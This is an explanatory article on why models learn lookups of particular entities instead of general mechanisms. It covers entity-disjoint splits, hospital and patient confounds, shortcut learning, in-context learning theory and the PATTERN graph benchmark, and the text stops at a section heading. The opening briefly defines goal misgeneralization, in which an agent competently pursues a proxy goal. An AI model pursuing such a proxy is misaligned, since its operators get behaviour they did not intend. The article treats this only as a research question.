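# Identifiers instead of mechanisms: how models learn who or where rather than why, and whether learned goals do the same

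## What it means for a model to rely on an identifier

The examples used to train a machine-learning model often fit more than one rule. A network that predicts whether a drug will work in a laboratory test may learn which chemical features matter, or it may learn to recognise each drug in its training data and return the result that drug usually gave. Both rules predict well for familiar drugs, but only the first is useful for new ones. The same ambiguity arises with patients, hospitals, towns, variable names in computer code and positions on a game board, and ordinary accuracy tests often do not reveal which rule a model has learned.

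An *entity* is a particular thing that recurs in the data, such as one drug, one patient or one town. An *identifier* is any input that singles out the entity, such as a name, an ID number, a coordinate or a fingerprint left in the data. The *mechanism* consists of the features and the rule that produce the outcome, and it holds for entities absent from training. A *lookup* is a solution that recognises the entity and returns what the model associated with it during training. A network can spread these associations across millions of weights, so a lookup need not be a literal table.

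Goals raise a similar problem, because an agent also learns them from situations that fit several explanations. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a proxy goal, one that produces nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal during training. Whether findings about predictions also hold for goals is an empirical question that the similarity alone cannot settle.

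### Lookups and rules

In an invented example, a laboratory tests 200 drugs 20 times each and records every result as active or inactive. Half of the drugs are active in 18 of their 20 tests, and the other half are inactive in 18 of 20.

The usual way to check a model is a *random split*, which shuffles the 4,000 results and uses 3,200 for training and the other 800 for testing. A typical drug then has about 16 results in training and 4 in the test set. A lookup that stores each drug's majority result from training will almost always store the right one, because only two of each drug's results differ from the majority, so it will score about 90%. An *entity-disjoint split*, which drug researchers call a cold split, puts all of a drug's results in either training or testing. If 160 drugs are used for training and 40 for testing, the lookup has no entry for any of the 40. If it guesses "active"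 every time, it is right on 90% of the results for half the drugs and 10% for the other half, which averages to 50%.

By comparison, a rule based on chemistry scores 85% on both splits. (If the rule gives one answer per drug, 85% means that it picks the right majority for 15 drugs in 16.) The lookup beats it by five points on the random split, so anyone choosing by that split would take the lookup, even though it does no better than chance on new compounds. The random split measured performance on new results for drugs already in the training data. No test result leaked into training, and the lookup did not overfit in the textbook sense, because it does well on results it never saw.

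The problem goes by several names. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a study of false statements by language models, calls it entity-level data leakage when questions about the same scientist appear on both sides of a split. In medicine, where one patient may supply many recordings, *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* calls it identity confounding.

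Family trees show why a lookup is of little use for people who were absent from training. If X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z. This rule applies to any family because it doesn't refer to particular people. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with a type of model that gives every person a vector, a list of numbers fitted during training. Training adjusts the vectors until Alice's vector plus a "parent" vector lands near Bob's, and Bob's plus the same "parent" vector lands near Charlie's. Adding a "grandparent" vector to Alice's then gives a result near Charlie's. The model has no fitted vectors for David and Eve, whose family was absent from training, so it has nothing to add the "grandparent" vector to.

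The model fails on David's family because it can describe a person only by a vector fitted to that person. If someone fitted vectors for the family from its parent links, the old "grandparent" vector would work there too, because it is roughly the "parent" vector taken twice. Rocha and colleagues therefore limit their claim to architectures that represent an entity by a free parameter, and they name neural networks that it doesn't cover. One of these, GraIL, describes each node of a graph by its position relative to the nodes in question, and it generalises to new graphs. They also apply the argument to language models, where it is weaker because a language model assembles an unfamiliar name from word pieces and can use facts about the person in the prompt.

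### Explicit and implicit identifiers

Some identifiers, such as ID numbers, names and coordinates, have their own fields in the data. Even a number that looks arbitrary can carry information. In a 2008 competition to detect breast cancer from mammograms, Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009), in *Medical Data Mining*, found that the patient ID predicted the disease. The malignancy rate was 36% for patients with IDs below 20,000, 1% for IDs between 100,000 and 500,000, and 1.7% for IDs above 4 million. The pattern held in the test data, and the team used it in its winning entry. The team suspected that the organisers had merged data from different institutions, but the organisers later explained that they had combined different time periods to obtain more positive cases.

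Deleting the ID column would have solved that case. Implicit identifiers are harder to remove because they are part of the data the model needs. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network to identify which hospital system a chest X-ray came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark left and right. Cropping out the token would not have helped much, because when the researchers divided each image into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital system with at least 95% certainty. Within one hospital, a network could also tell emergency patients from ward patients without error. The two departments used scanners from different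 manufacturers, which the researchers noticed only when they inspected the images by hand.

A model can also identify people from recordings of their brain activity. In *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026) studied two-second segments of such recordings from 63 people, 33 of whom had major depression. They scored a classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC for depression was 0.9996 when the training and test data contained segments from the same people, and 0.939 when they contained different people. They then trained another classifier only to recognise the individuals, without medical labels, and afterwards replaced each recognised person with that person's diagnosis. Scored per person rather than per segment, this lookup reached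 an AUC of 1.000, as did the classifier trained on the diagnoses when the same people were in both sets. The 0.939 indicates that the recordings also contain a real signal of the illness, whose strength could not be measured when the training and test data shared people.

A protein's overall sequence can also serve as an identifier. Related sequences tend to have similar properties, so a model can predict those properties by recognising the family, without learning which features cause them. *Refnd* (2026) examined a random split between training and test data for a model that predicts how strongly peptides (short protein chains) kill microbes. In the test set, 1,494 peptides closely resembled one in the training set and only 231 did not.

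### Shortcut learning

Relying on an identifier is a form of shortcut learning, a term that Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) used in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* to group a wider set of related problems. They sort the decision rules a network might learn by how far each one holds up. Many rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same source, which is overfitting. A shortcut works on both but fails when conditions change, while the intended solution continues to work.

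Their toy case is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes elsewhere. In effect it had learned a table with four entries, one per corner. *Shortcuts*, a popular version of the paper in The Gradient, argues that location and shape are both valid solutions given the training data, so there is no reason to expect the network to prefer shape. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because its design makes it largely insensitive to an object's location. When both solutions fit the data, the architecture and training process determine which one the network learns, in ways that theory can partly predict.

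Some shortcuts don't involve an identifier. A classifier that spots cows by the grass around them has learned about a type of background, and it would work on a new meadow. A pneumonia detector that recognises the hospital and predicts from its usual rate of disease has learned about particular places. This difference affects the remedy. Adding photographs of cows on grass leaves the grass shortcut intact, even if the meadows are new, whereas an entity-disjoint split, in which no hospital appears in both the training and test data, directly exposes reliance on an identifier.

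Geirhos and colleagues remark that a lookup table would work just as well if the aim were to reproduce a dataset's labels. Their point is that the aim is nearly always something else.

### When identifiers are legitimate

Relying on an identifier is sensible when the same entity will come back and the question is about that entity. A phone that unlocks for its owner's face should recognise that one person, and a shop that recommends books to a returning customer should use what that customer bought before. Ugail and colleagues point out that the person-specific signature in brain recordings, which spoils a test of diagnosis, is what a system for verifying identity needs.

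The choice between the lookup and the chemical rule therefore depends on how often new entities turn up. In the invented drug example, let *q* be the share of future queries that concern new drugs. The lookup's expected accuracy is 0.9(1 − *q*) + 0.5*q*, or 0.9 − 0.4*q*, and the rule's is always 0.85, so the lookup is more accurate when *q* is below 1/8. Using the lookup for known drugs and the rule for new ones would be better still. *ModelLens* (2026), a system that recommends machine-learning models for a given dataset, is trained to handle both known and new entities. It gives each known model and dataset its own learned vector, and during training it randomly replaces some of these vectors with a shared "unknown" vector. The system must then use names, descriptions and other attributes, which are all it will have for a new model or dataset.

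The source of an identifier's information also matters. Rosset and colleagues argue that the patient ID would be a fair input if it tracked regions with different rates of cancer, though a direct record of the region would be better. It would be illegitimate if patients had received their numbers because they had cancer, since a doctor would not yet know this about a new patient. Their evidence pointed to the second case.

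### Present, represented, used

Three claims about identifiers are easy to confuse but need separate evidence: that the identifier is present in the input, that the network represents it internally, and that the output depends on it.

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network solely to detect which hospital an image came from. Its success shows that information identifying the hospital is present in the pixels, but a pneumonia model trained on the same pixels might not use it.

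The standard tool for testing what a network represents is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a property from the network's internal activations. Pathology offers an example, because hospitals differ in how they stain and scan tissue. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) examined ten large networks pretrained on tissue images. A simple classifier using the vectors from one of these networks identified which of five medical centres an image came from with 99.3% accuracy, and which of five cancer types it showed with 83% accuracy.

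A property that a probe can read may have no effect on the model's output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that later layers never access. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both this mismatch and its reverse in image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects, but replacing those parts no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. A probe's failure to find an identifier is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores it.

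Showing that a model relies on an identifier requires changing something and observing the output. A *counterfactual test* changes one aspect of the input, holds the rest fixed and compares the model's answers. A renaming test changes the identifier and keeps the mechanism, so the answer should stay the same. A mechanism-breaking test keeps the identifier recognisable but changes the mechanism, so the answer should change. Researchers can also intervene internally by editing the model's activations or weights. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) caution in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that such an edit can show that a component matters without showing what it does.

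Zech and colleagues trained a model to detect pneumonia on X-rays from NIH and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUC was 0.931 on a mixture of the two, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Within a single hospital the identifier is constant and cannot help to rank patients, so a drop of this size suggests that much of the pooled score came from telling the hospitals apart. Ranking the pooled patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai.

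They then built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When 5% of the patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 on patients from a third hospital system, in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, but the direction is clear. The hospital was presumably just as easy to identify from the X-rays in both cases, but a model gained more in training by using it when the rates differed.

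In pathology the evidence for dependence is more indirect. De Jong and colleagues classified each tissue image by its nearest neighbours among the vectors and looked at the mistakes. For the worst network, the closest neighbours of the wrong cancer type came from the same medical centre as the image in more than 95% of cases, against 20% expected by chance. This ties the errors to the centre for that kind of classifier, which uses the whole vector. A classifier trained to pick out the relevant parts might do better. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites an evaluation of 20 newer networks, none of which was fully robust to differences between centres, and in November 2026 *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) still proposed a remedy for sensitivity to stains and scanners.

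## Theory: when a lookup beats a rule

The pneumonia model in Zech and colleagues' experiment relied more heavily on the hospital when the hospital predicted more of the outcome. The choice between a lookup and a rule is a trade-off between how well each fits the training data and how much the model has to store. A lookup needs an entry for every entity, while a rule stays the same size however many entities there are.

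### The cost of an entry

Suppose that a training set has *n* examples about *N* entities, that a lookup stores *b* bits for each entity, and that the rule takes *K* bits to write down. Let *l* be a solution's average loss per example, also in bits. A coin-toss guess between two answers costs one bit, and a correct answer given with certainty costs nothing. The lookup is cheaper when

*N·b* + *n·l*(lookup) < *K* + *n·l*(rule).

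Each side adds the size of a solution to the errors it leaves. If both solutions fit equally well, the loss terms cancel and only size matters. With *b* = 1 and *K* = 5,000, a lookup for 100 entities takes 100 bits, far fewer than the rule. A lookup for 10,000 entities takes 10,000 bits, so the rule is the smaller solution.

A lookup often fits the training data better because it can fit quirks of individual entities that the rule misses. If the rule loses 0.05 bits more per example in the earlier case with 10,000 entities, the lookup makes up for its extra 5,000 bits of size after 100,000 examples, or ten per entity. The lookup's advantage therefore grows with more examples of the same entities and shrinks with more entities.

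In the invented drug laboratory, the lookup stores one bit for each of 200 drugs, or 200 bits. If each solution's confidence equals its accuracy, the lookup's loss is about 0.47 bits per result and the chemical rule's is about 0.61. Over the 3,200 training results, the lookup's total is about 1,700 bits, including the 200 it stores. The rule's total is about 1,950 bits even without the bits needed to write it down, so the lookup is better on this measure however simple the chemistry is.

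This is a heuristic, because gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts weights to reduce the training loss and does not necessarily minimise this sum. A rule with a short description may be hard for a particular network to represent, and a network can also mix the two solutions. The sum covers only the training data, so the solution with the smaller sum may still do worse on new entities.

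### Transformers trained on more and more tasks

In-context learning is a good test because researchers can write down both the ideal lookup and the ideal rule. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, receives a few examples in its prompt and must continue the pattern with its weights unchanged. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) defined a task as a hidden list of eight numbers that determines how an output depends on eight inputs. Each prompt held up to 16 noisy input-output pairs from one task. The task corresponds to the entity, and the pairs are the fingerprint that identifies it.

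The ideal lookup stores every list from training and averages them, giving more weight to lists that fit the pairs in the prompt. The ideal rule is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the list from the pairs alone, so it works for any task. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the lookup and did poorly on new tasks. With tens of thousands, it matched ridge regression on new tasks, even though the lookup would have had a lower training loss.

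More training examples per task made the transformer more like the lookup, as the inequality implies, when the number of tasks was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768. Above that threshold, more examples made it more like the rule, which the inequality does not explain. As expected, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) lowered the threshold, and extra capacity raised it in small transformers.

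Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the trade-off into a formula that they could fit to data. One of their three settings uses urns of coloured balls. Each training sequence comes from one of a fixed set of urns, and the model predicts the next ball. A lookup works out which known urn is in use, while the rule counts the colours drawn so far. In the notation used above, their log-odds in favour of the lookup are

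γ·*n*^(1 − α)·Δ*l* − ln 2·(*S*(lookup)^β − *S*(rule)^β),

where *n* is the amount of training, Δ*l* is the lookup's advantage in average loss, and *S* is a solution's size in bits, estimated by compressing its code and data. Early in training the size term dominates and favours the rule. The loss term then grows, though more slowly than *n*, and can eventually tip the balance to the lookup. A transformer may therefore learn the general rule first and abandon it later.

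The three constants α, β and γ are fitted, so the formula cannot predict in advance where the switch will come in a new setting. But after Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them on some training conditions, the formula also predicted the transformers' outputs in others. Across 72 combinations of network width, prompt length and task size, the mean R² for regression was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit. Wider networks favoured the lookup more, and their fitted penalty on size was smaller. All three settings had only two serious candidate solutions, which is rarely guaranteed with real data.

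*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) gives a later theory of the urn setting that removes the fitted constants. It treats each urn as a topic, defined by its word frequencies, and each sequence as a document. The general rule predicts each word with probability (*c* + 1)/(*t* + *V*), where *c* is how often the word has appeared in the document, *t* is the number of words so far and *V* is the vocabulary size. The amount of training text needed to learn this rule does not depend on the number of topics. The lookup has to estimate about *V* frequencies for each of *D* topics, and its excess loss is roughly *D·V* divided by twice the number of training words. The lookup becomes worthwhile only once the training words outnumber *D·V*, which is about 16,000 for 512 topics and a vocabulary of 32 words.

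The loss of one-layer transformers on new topics followed both scales. It fell early, at a point that did not depend on *D*, and rose again once the training text reached about *D·V* words. With a 64-word vocabulary and only 32 topics, they did worse on new topics than assigning every word equal probability would have. With 8,192 topics, they followed the general rule on both old and new topics.

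Cagnetta and Christensen object to using the word "memorisation" for the first outcome, because the network stores the topics rather than the training documents. Likewise, the drug lookup stores drugs rather than individual test results.

Other work supports the general pattern. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the training loss always fell, but the test loss rose during training with 10 tasks and fell with 100. But the number of tasks may be a crude measure of variety. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon (2026) measures variety by how little the tasks' underlying directions overlap, so a thousand near-copies of one task would add little variety. Kwon shows that more variety of this kind improves generalisation and speeds up learning in a simplified transformer.

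Researchers disagree about whether enough variety in the training tasks can keep a network on the rule permanently. Raventós and colleagues trained a small transformer four times longer and found the threshold in the same place. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) estimates that about 7,000 tasks are enough in its own setting, by extrapolating from how long networks trained on fewer tasks kept to the rule. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards the lookup even at high variety, and Cagnetta and Christensen argue that the switch is inevitable as the training text grows, unless something limits the network or its training. The first two results could reflect training runs that were too short to show the drift. Either way, variety delays the lookup, and a developer only needs the delay to outlast the training run. The thresholds come from small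 networks on artificial tasks, so the numbers should not be applied to drugs or patients.

### When more entities do not help

In all these experiments, a new task has a familiar format. Its input-output pairs are numbers like those in training, so the weights that process them have already learned something useful. If a new entity is represented by an unfamiliar symbol, variety in training may not help at all.

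Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper prove this for a simple rule in *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021). A learner sees two-letter words, some good (AA, GG, LL, MM) and some bad (AG, LM, GL, MA). Most people would then call YY good and YZ bad, because the good words repeat a letter. Let *L*(*D*, *w*) be the score the learner gives word *w* after training on data *D*. Let τ swap Y and Z in the second position only, so that it turns YY into YZ.

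The proof needs two conditions. The relabelling must leave the training data unchanged, which it does here because no training word contains Y or Z. The learner must also treat relabelled data alike: if someone relabels both the training data and the test word, the score must stay the same. Then

*L*(*D*, YZ) = *L*(τ(*D*), τ(YY)) = *L*(*D*, YY).

The first step holds because τ(*D*) is *D* and τ(YY) is YZ. The second step is the condition on the learner. The valid word and the invalid word therefore get the same score, so at least one score is wrong.

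Whether a network meets the second condition depends on how the letters are encoded. In a one-hot encoding, each letter has its own input, which is 1 when the letter is present and 0 otherwise, so swapping Y and Z only swaps two inputs. The weights on those inputs start out random, without favouring either letter, and nothing in the training words distinguishes the two. Brugiapaglia and colleagues show that the condition holds for standard networks trained by gradient descent, and extend the result to recurrent networks, which use the same weights for the first and second letters of a word. Because the starting weights are random, the two scores are equal in distribution. A single trained network may score YY higher by chance, but networks show no such tendency over many runs.

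Adding more letters to the training set would not change this, since the inputs for Y and Z would still be inactive throughout training. An ID column has the same problem with a new drug. An encoding in which new entities share parts with old ones avoids it. When the researchers gave each letter a random pattern with three of 26 inputs active, Y and Z overlapped with letters from training, and the proof no longer applied. Averaged over 40 runs, feedforward networks then scored YY and ZZ above YZ and ZY, but the separation was far from clean. With one-hot codes, or other codes in which the letters were mutually perpendicular, the scores showed no pattern.

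A second experiment used handwritten digits. One network recognised the digits and passed its ten output probabilities to another, which judged whether two digits matched. The second network was trained only on digits 0 to 7 and then tested on 8s and 9s. It generalised better when the recogniser had trained for one pass through the data rather than twelve. A well-trained recogniser puts nearly all its probability on one digit, which is close to a one-hot code, while a poorly trained one produces outputs that overlap somewhat between digits.

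The result applies only to particular combinations of encoding, architecture and training method, so it does not show that neural networks in general cannot learn such rules. Brugiapaglia and colleagues leave transformers as an open question. Rocha and colleagues, who make the related argument about fitted vectors, cite a network by Webb and colleagues that does apply rules to new entities. Building in an operation that compares two inputs removes the second condition, because a swap in one position would then change what the network computes.

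### Cues that predict equally well

The inequality also implies that when two solutions fit equally well, a model should learn the simpler one. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* by training networks on images where colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the class perfectly. For example, every object in the first class might be small, square and red, and every object in the second larger, round and blue. The researchers then tested the networks on mixed combinations, where each cue pointed to a different class.

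All three types of network relied on colour far more than on the other cues. In two of them, accuracy for colour was close to 100%, which left accuracy for the other cues at the one-in-three rate expected by chance. When the researchers removed colour from the competing cues, the networks relied most on size. On photographs of faces, they relied on ethnicity more than gender, and on gender more than age. These three cues together did not fully account for the networks' accuracy, so the networks probably used another cue as well. The ranking of cues was stable over ten runs with different starting weights.

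Scimeca and colleagues attribute the order in which networks prefer cues to the length of each cue's shortest description. Earlier theoretical work had found that far more settings of a network's weights produce simple functions than complex ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple one. The paper's estimates of complexity matched the observed preferences well, and solutions based on preferred cues lay in flatter, wider regions of the loss surface. This suggests why gradient descent might favour short descriptions even though the training objective does not reward them.

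None of these cues identifies an entity, since any number of objects can be red. The experiment supports a general preference for simple solutions but doesn't show where an identifier would rank among the cues. A pretrained model has also already learned some features more strongly than others, so the order in which it favors them may not follow description length.

### Generalising from facts learned by rote

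In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) found that language models can use facts memorized entity by entity in forms other than the one in which they learned them. They invented 100 facts for each of five relations, such as mother and author, and joined each pair of names with a meaningless token. The model trained on these strings for 20 passes, until it could complete them. It then trained for one pass on 50 of the facts, phrased as ordinary questions.

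This was enough to attach a meaning to the token. Accuracy on facts outside the 50 reached 0.76, and the model could also answer reworded questions and questions in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. The effect appeared in eight models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. In a test with facts about authors, more rote learning raised accuracy on reworded questions from 0.35 after three passes to 0.98 after 20. Even a single fact with a single question, repeated for eight passes, gave an accuracy of 0.76.

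The finding refutes the idea that rote storage prevents flexible use. It doesn't show a lookup turning into a rule for new entities, because the model had memorised every test fact in the first phase. It couldn't have known the mother of an invented person it had not seen in training. The way of asking generalised, but the answers still came from stored entries. Wu and colleagues also warn that a little further training could attach a harmful meaning to facts a model had memorised harmlessly.

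### Making the lookup less attractive

Developers can change either side of the inequality. They can raise *N*, at the extreme by putting a new entity in every example, as researchers do when they plant a new pattern in every training graph. They can also make the identifier less reliable, which raises the lookup's loss.

*ID dropout*, the random replacement of learned vectors in *ModelLens*, works this way. If *e*(*i*) is the vector for entity *i* and *e*(unknown) is the shared replacement, each training example uses

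*e*(unknown) with probability *p*, and *e*(*i*) with probability 1 − *p*.

A pure lookup can only guess when the vector is missing. If that happens in a fraction *p* of examples, its average loss rises to (1 − *p*)·*l*(lookup) + *p*·*l*(guess), while a rule based on descriptions is unaffected. In the earlier case of 100 entities, the lookup was 4,900 bits smaller than the rule. If both solutions normally lose 0.5 bits per example, a blind guess loses 1 bit and *p* is 0.1, the lookup now loses an extra 0.05 bits per example. The rule therefore has the lower total of size and loss after 98,000 examples. In practice the network can keep both, and use the stored vector when there is one.

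*ModelLens* reports how well its rankings agree with the true order of performance, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. It scored 0.868 when filling gaps in the records of known datasets, 0.745 for 609 new datasets and 0.402 for 375 new models. The best competing method scored 0.763, 0.253 and 0.307. These scores are for the whole system, so they don't isolate the contribution of ID dropout. The drop to 0.402 suggests that a new model's name, description and other attributes only partly replace a track record. Dropout also prevents the system from using or improving what it has stored about the entity in a share *p* of the training examples.

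Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, went further and removed names from the training text. A program replaced the name of each person, place or organisation with a placeholder such as PERSON184. The placeholder stayed the same within a document but had no fixed meaning across documents, so the model could follow who did what in a story but could not accumulate facts about anyone. The researchers trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the names were replaced. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of a pair with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens (words or word pieces). SQuAD consists of questions about passages, and LAMA consists of factual statements to complete.

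| Test | Ordinary model | Name-free model |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, with the passage | 49.8 | 56.7 |
| SQuAD, without the passage | 27.5 | 1.9 |
| LAMA, with supporting text | 38.9 | 45.6 |
| LAMA, without supporting text | 33.8 | 3.7 |

The name-free model was better at using information in its prompt but almost useless without it. Its stated confidence also matched its accuracy more closely, with an average calibration error of 0.076 compared with 0.104. In another test, models with half as much training answered questions from retrieved Wikipedia passages. The name-free model declined to answer more often, but its score rose from 35.7 to 44.9 on one set of questions. Other ways of corrupting the training text, including shuffling the names, helped only slightly, so the benefit does not seem to come from noise in general.

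The name-free models had drawbacks besides the lost facts. Their pretraining loss was higher, and anyone who uses one must replace the names in each input and restore them in the output. The program also missed 10 to 13% of names, and a description such as "the 44th President" can identify a person without a name. The largest models had 3 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the gains would hold at the scale of current commercial systems, which have far more capacity to store the identifying details that remain.

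## Re-dividing the data so that test entities are new

Removing names from the training text changes what a model can store. It takes less work to keep the model as it is and test it only on entities absent from training. This entity-disjoint split needs no access to the network's internals, but its result can be hard to interpret. A model may do worse on new entities because it relied on recognising old ones, or because the new ones are harder for any method to predict. With real data, nobody knows how well a perfect rule would have done. Researchers can work this out for an artificial benchmark because they can read the program that generated the data.

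### A benchmark with 100 reused patterns

PATTERN is a standard test for graph neural networks, which process data made of nodes and the edges that join them. Each example is a random "host" graph with a smaller random graph, the pattern, planted inside it. The network must label every node as pattern or host. At least 37 papers from 2024 to 2026 report scores on PATTERN. *PATTERN Can Be Solved from Memory* (Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi, 2026) showed that the program that generates the data draws only 100 patterns. Each one appears in 100 training graphs, 20 validation graphs and 20 test graphs, so every pattern in the test set also occurs in training. Only the host and the edges that connect it to the pattern are new each time.

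Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi built a lookup for this benchmark. It copies the 100 patterns from the training labels and searches each test graph for exact matches in both the edges and the node features (each node has one of three values). PATTERN's usual score averages the percentage of pattern nodes labelled correctly and the percentage of host nodes labelled correctly, so labelling every node "host" scores 50. The lookup scored 96.6 on the official test split without fitting a model, compared with 89.8 for the best published network in their comparison.

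The lookup works because a large pattern is an almost perfect fingerprint. If edges are treated as independent, the expected number of accidental copies of a pattern with *m* nodes in a host with *N* nodes is roughly

*N*(*N* − 1)…(*N* − *m* + 1) · 3^(−*m*) · (*p*(1 − *p*))^(*m*(*m* − 1)/4),

where *p* is the share of host node pairs that an edge joins, about 0.38. The first part counts the ways to pick *m* nodes in order. The power of 3 is the chance that their features match, and the last part is the chance that every edge and every gap matches. In a typical host of about 97 nodes, this gives 7 accidental copies of a 10-node pattern but only 0.00000002 of a 14-node one. The lookup found the exact planted nodes in 99.7% of the test graphs whose pattern had at least 14 nodes. Its errors came from the small patterns.

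The researchers built a second baseline, the *pattern-blind predictor*, to find out what a network could achieve without recognising any pattern. It is given the generator's probabilities but not which patterns the generator drew. The host graph consists of five groups of nodes. An edge joins two nodes from the same group with probability 0.5 and two from different groups with probability 0.35, while a pattern node connects to every other node with probability 0.5. Pattern nodes therefore tend to have more edges. The predictor treats the pattern as a sixth group, samples many plausible groupings of the graph, and calculates the share of samples in which each node falls in the sixth group. It labels a node "pattern" when that share exceeds 17.7%, the proportion of pattern nodes in the training data, because this threshold suits a score that weights the two classes equally.

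The pattern-blind predictor scored 86.8 on the official split. Logistic regression, a simple linear method, scored 86.6 using statistics about the edges within two steps of each node, and 85.2 using only each node's number of edges and the size of the graph. Of the networks compared, none published by 2023 beat the pattern-blind predictor by more than 0.4 points. The three best later networks beat it by 1.9 to 3.0 points, so they probably used something besides edge density.

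The researchers then wrote their own version of the generator and drew three sets of 500 new graphs. The graphs in the familiar set carry the 100 training patterns. Each graph in the fresh and size-matched sets has a newly drawn pattern, but the size-matched patterns have the same numbers of nodes as the familiar ones. The researchers retrained five published networks with the networks' released settings. The table shows each network's scores, averaged over three or four runs, and the last column is the difference between the familiar and size-matched scores.

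| Method | Official split | Familiar patterns | Fresh patterns | Loss at matched size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatedGCN-PE | 86.7 | 86.6 | 86.2 | 0.4 |
| GRIT | 87.2 | 87.0 | 85.7 | 1.1 |
| CKGConv | 88.5 | 88.2 | 84.5 | 3.4 |
| GRASS | 90.4 | 90.2 | 81.9 | 8.1 |
| PPGT | 90.7 | 90.5 | 82.4 | 8.1 |
| Two-hop regression | 86.6 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 0.0 |
| Pattern-blind predictor | 86.8 | 86.5 | 86.4 | 0.1 |
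| Lookup | 96.6 | 96.9 | 50.6 | – |

GRASS and PPGT led on the official split but came last on fresh patterns. The simple regression, fitted to the same training data, beat every run of all five networks on fresh patterns. Scores on the familiar set stayed close to the official ones, which rules out some other oddity in the new graphs.

GRASS and PPGT dropped to about 82, well below the pattern-blind predictor. A network that had learned to recognise the 100 patterns and, separately, to detect a dense group of nodes would have dropped only to about 86.4 when recognition failed. What these two learned about the training patterns seems to have partly displaced the general skill, or to have interfered with it on new graphs. The experiments did not include an analysis of the networks' internals, so they don't show which explanation is right.

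Two other graph benchmarks, CLUSTER and Minesweeper, don't plant any structure that recurs from graph to graph. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi estimated the best score possible on each from the generator's rules alone, and no published network did better. For CLUSTER, the estimate was 82.3 and the best published score was 81.6. For Minesweeper, which is scored on a different scale, the figures were 99.86 and 99.55. These estimates are approximate, but they suggest that a score well above the pattern-blind predictor's on PATTERN is itself a sign that a network is using the reused patterns.

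### Retraining to find the cause

To test whether reuse causes the gap, the researchers trained CKGConv without 20 of the 100 patterns and scored it on the official test graphs that carry those 20. It scored 3.3 to 5.1 points lower than a CKGConv that had the same random start but was trained on all 100 patterns. Both networks were tested on the same graphs, so the graphs' difficulty cannot explain the difference.

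Next, they gave every training and validation graph its own pattern. The score on fresh patterns rose by about two points, to the level of the pattern-blind predictor. The score on the official split fell to that level too, because the network had lost its advantage on reused patterns. One pattern per graph is the extreme case of raising the number of entities until a lookup no longer helps.

In the third experiment, the researchers drew three new libraries of 100 patterns and reused each library as PATTERN does. The resulting networks scored 1.6 to 2.1 points above the pattern-blind predictor on test graphs with patterns from their own library, and 1.5 to 2.4 points below it on test graphs with fresh patterns. They also scored below it on the official split, whose patterns were new to them. Reusing any 100 patterns is therefore enough to produce the gap in CKGConv with its usual training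 settings.

Differences in training length complicate the comparison a little. Developers normally stop training when the validation score is best. When the validation graphs also reuse patterns, that point comes much later, and long training may itself encourage recognition. But at the same, earlier point, the networks trained with reuse were already 0.4 to 1.2 points behind on the official split. A developer who wants a model to work on new entities therefore needs new entities in the validation set as well as the test set.

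The retraining experiment covered only CKGConv, so the causal evidence is weaker for GRASS and PPGT. Their retrained versions also scored about a point above the published results, although the PPGT run closest to its published score still lost 6.4 points on fresh patterns. The official split is valid for its stated purpose, because PATTERN's creators described the task as finding a fixed pattern in new graphs, and a lookup is a legitimate way to do that. The scores are misleading only if readers take them as evidence that a network can find patterns it has never seen.

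### Four ways to split drugs and proteins

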